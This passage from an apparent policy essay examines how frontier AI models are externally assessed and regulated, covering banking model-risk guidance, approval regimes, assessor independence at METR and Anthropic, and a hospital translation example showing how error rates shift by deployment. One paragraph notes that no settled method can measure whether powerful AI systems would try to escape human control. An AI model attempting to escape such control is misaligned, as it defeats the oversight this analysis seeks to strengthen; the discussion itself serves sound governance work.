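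None of these state laws requires the hospital to re-examine its translation tool, because the duties fall on developers. Banking provides an example of a duty on deployers. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks, in guidance on model risk (SR 11-7), to subject their models to "effective challenge". The people doing this needed the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence to get a model changed. They could work for the bank, as long as they were independent enough of the staff who built and used the model.

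In April 2026, however, the US banking agencies issued new guidance, SR 26-2, that excludes generative and agentic AI from model risk management. The guidance covers a conventional statistical model that scores loan applicants, but not an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts. The bank remains responsible for what the agent does and can choose to have it validated. If the agent is built on a frontier model, state law would cover the model's developer and the banking guidance would cover the bank's simpler models, but neither would require an independent check of the agent in use.

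### Approval before release

Under all the arrangements described so far, a developer can release a frontier model over its assessors' objections. Approval regulation would prevent this by making it illegal to market a product until a regulator had approved it based on safety tests. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for only the largest AI projects. A developer would need one approval for large-scale training and another for deployment, and scrutiny would continue after release. The proposal draws on how US agencies approve medicines and aircraft.

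Requiring a reviewer's approval would help the reviewer obtain evidence. If Anthropic declines to show METR a document, METR can do little more than mention the refusal, whereas a regulator could withhold permission until it had seen the document. The requirement would also apply equally to competitors. Anthropic now declines to make some safety commitments on its own because it fears that less careful companies would overtake it. In its policy, it suggests that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

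Practical objections are harder to answer, and the first is that few people have the necessary expertise. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, has staff inside the company and is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. If its methods miss a problem, they could miss it at both companies. A new regulator would have to hire from the same small group of specialists. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face has said that access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

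Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" and "auditing", because no settled method can measure whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. An approval would then rest on the private judgement of a few experts. This is a strong argument against certifying a model as free of dangerous goals, but a weaker one against checking whether a developer isolated its test network, ran the tests it promised or reported an incident on time.

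Confidentiality limits private assessors more than it would limit a regulator. A statute can compel disclosure and punish leaks, so a regulator would not have to negotiate for each document. But the public would still have to take its conclusions on trust, and a central store of developers' secrets would attract thieves. A partial solution is to publish the claim, the method and the verdict while keeping sensitive evidence private, so that independent experts could at least criticise the method.

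Approval also takes time. METR published its review of the automated-research risks from Anthropic's July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it applied to. At the pace METR reports, the time horizon of the newest models roughly doubles in that period. A regulator that took that long over every update would delay improvements as well as dangerous changes, and the hospital's patients might wait months for a version that made fewer mistakes. Salvador would require approval only for the largest projects, which would reduce these delays but not eliminate them.

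The most awkward objection is that assessors may depend on the companies they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, live with or are in a relationship with someone there, but not those who are friends with its staff or share offices with them.

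Unpaid assessors can still depend on the developer. METR was not paid for its Mythos 5.1 evaluation, and Transluce accepts no money for its pilot, but an assessor whose reputation rests on inside access has a reason to avoid losing it. In its autumn reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's methods and questioned its position on a threshold, which is some evidence against excessive deference. But the assessors still lack authority over the developer. Anthropic likens its embedded assessors to bank examiners, but it can dismiss them, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

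Much depends on who chooses the assessor. Suppose five qualified assessors each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, independently of one another. If the developer could sound out all five and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass the model is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

If a regulator picked one at random, the chance would stay at 20 percent. The regulator could also fund assessments through a levy on all large developers and require every verdict to be published, which would make unwelcome verdicts harder to discard. But regulators can also become dependent on an industry, because they often rely on its experts and may later work for it.

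Even with better assessors, a regulator could not certify a general-purpose model for every hospital, bank and school that might use it, because the model has no defined conditions of use. The regulator could still reasonably refuse to approve a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, or whose developer cannot keep it secure. The case for approval is therefore much better for a few severe risks than for general fitness.

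### Dividing the work

The hospital's overall error rate depends on how often the model fails on each kind of letter and how common each kind is. This suggests a practical division of work, in which the developer assesses the model and the hospital assesses its deployment. A developer can estimate the error rates by testing each new version on many kinds of letter, but only the hospital knows how many of each kind it sends. If an update makes the model better with letters about adults but much worse with letters about children, the effect on the hospital's overall error rate depends on how many of each it sends.

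| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors in letters about adults | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Dangerous errors in letters about children | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Overall rate for an average customer, with 0.5 percent of letters about children | 0.50 per 1,000 | 0.35 per 1,000 |
| Overall rate for a hospital with 10 percent of letters about children | 0.55 per 1,000 | 2.2 per 1,000 |

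The developer could truthfully announce that the update had reduced dangerous errors by 30 percent for its average customer, even if such errors had quadrupled at this hospital. An assessor embedded with the developer might confirm the announcement and still miss the problem. If the developer published the error rate for each group, the hospital could calculate its own risk before switching and then check the result on a sample of its letters.

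For risks that hardly depend on the application, such as help with weapons, the developer should assess the model before release, because only the developer can run every test and change the safeguards. An assessor with inside access should check that work, and a regulator should be able to act on the assessor's findings. A hospital that uses the model can help only by reporting anything suspicious.

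For ordinary errors, the hospital should be responsible for the boundary and decide when to narrow it. A clinician outside the team that bought the tool could review samples, much as banks separate the people who build models from those who challenge them. This reviewer would not be fully independent but would know the patients. The reviewer could call in an outside assessor when the stakes were high or the results were disputed.

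Re-examination by developers and customers fails if they don't share information. The developer must announce new versions early enough for customers to test them, and customers must report serious errors back. Pooling these reports also reveals problems that no single customer could find. A sample of 100 letters at one hospital would probably miss a rise in dangerous errors from one in 1,000 to one in 200. If 20 similar hospitals each check 100 letters and combine the results, they should find about ten errors at the higher rate, versus about two at the lower one. The developer could collect these results, but a regulator or a shared safety body would have less reason to play down bad results.

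Small deployers will need more help. A village clinic cannot employ a specialist to test language models, but several clinics with similar letters could share the cost of one assessment, and each could check that its own use matched the conditions tested. The provider of a consumer agent must assess both the model and its use, and there is no deployer to contradict it, so outside assessment is particularly important for these products.
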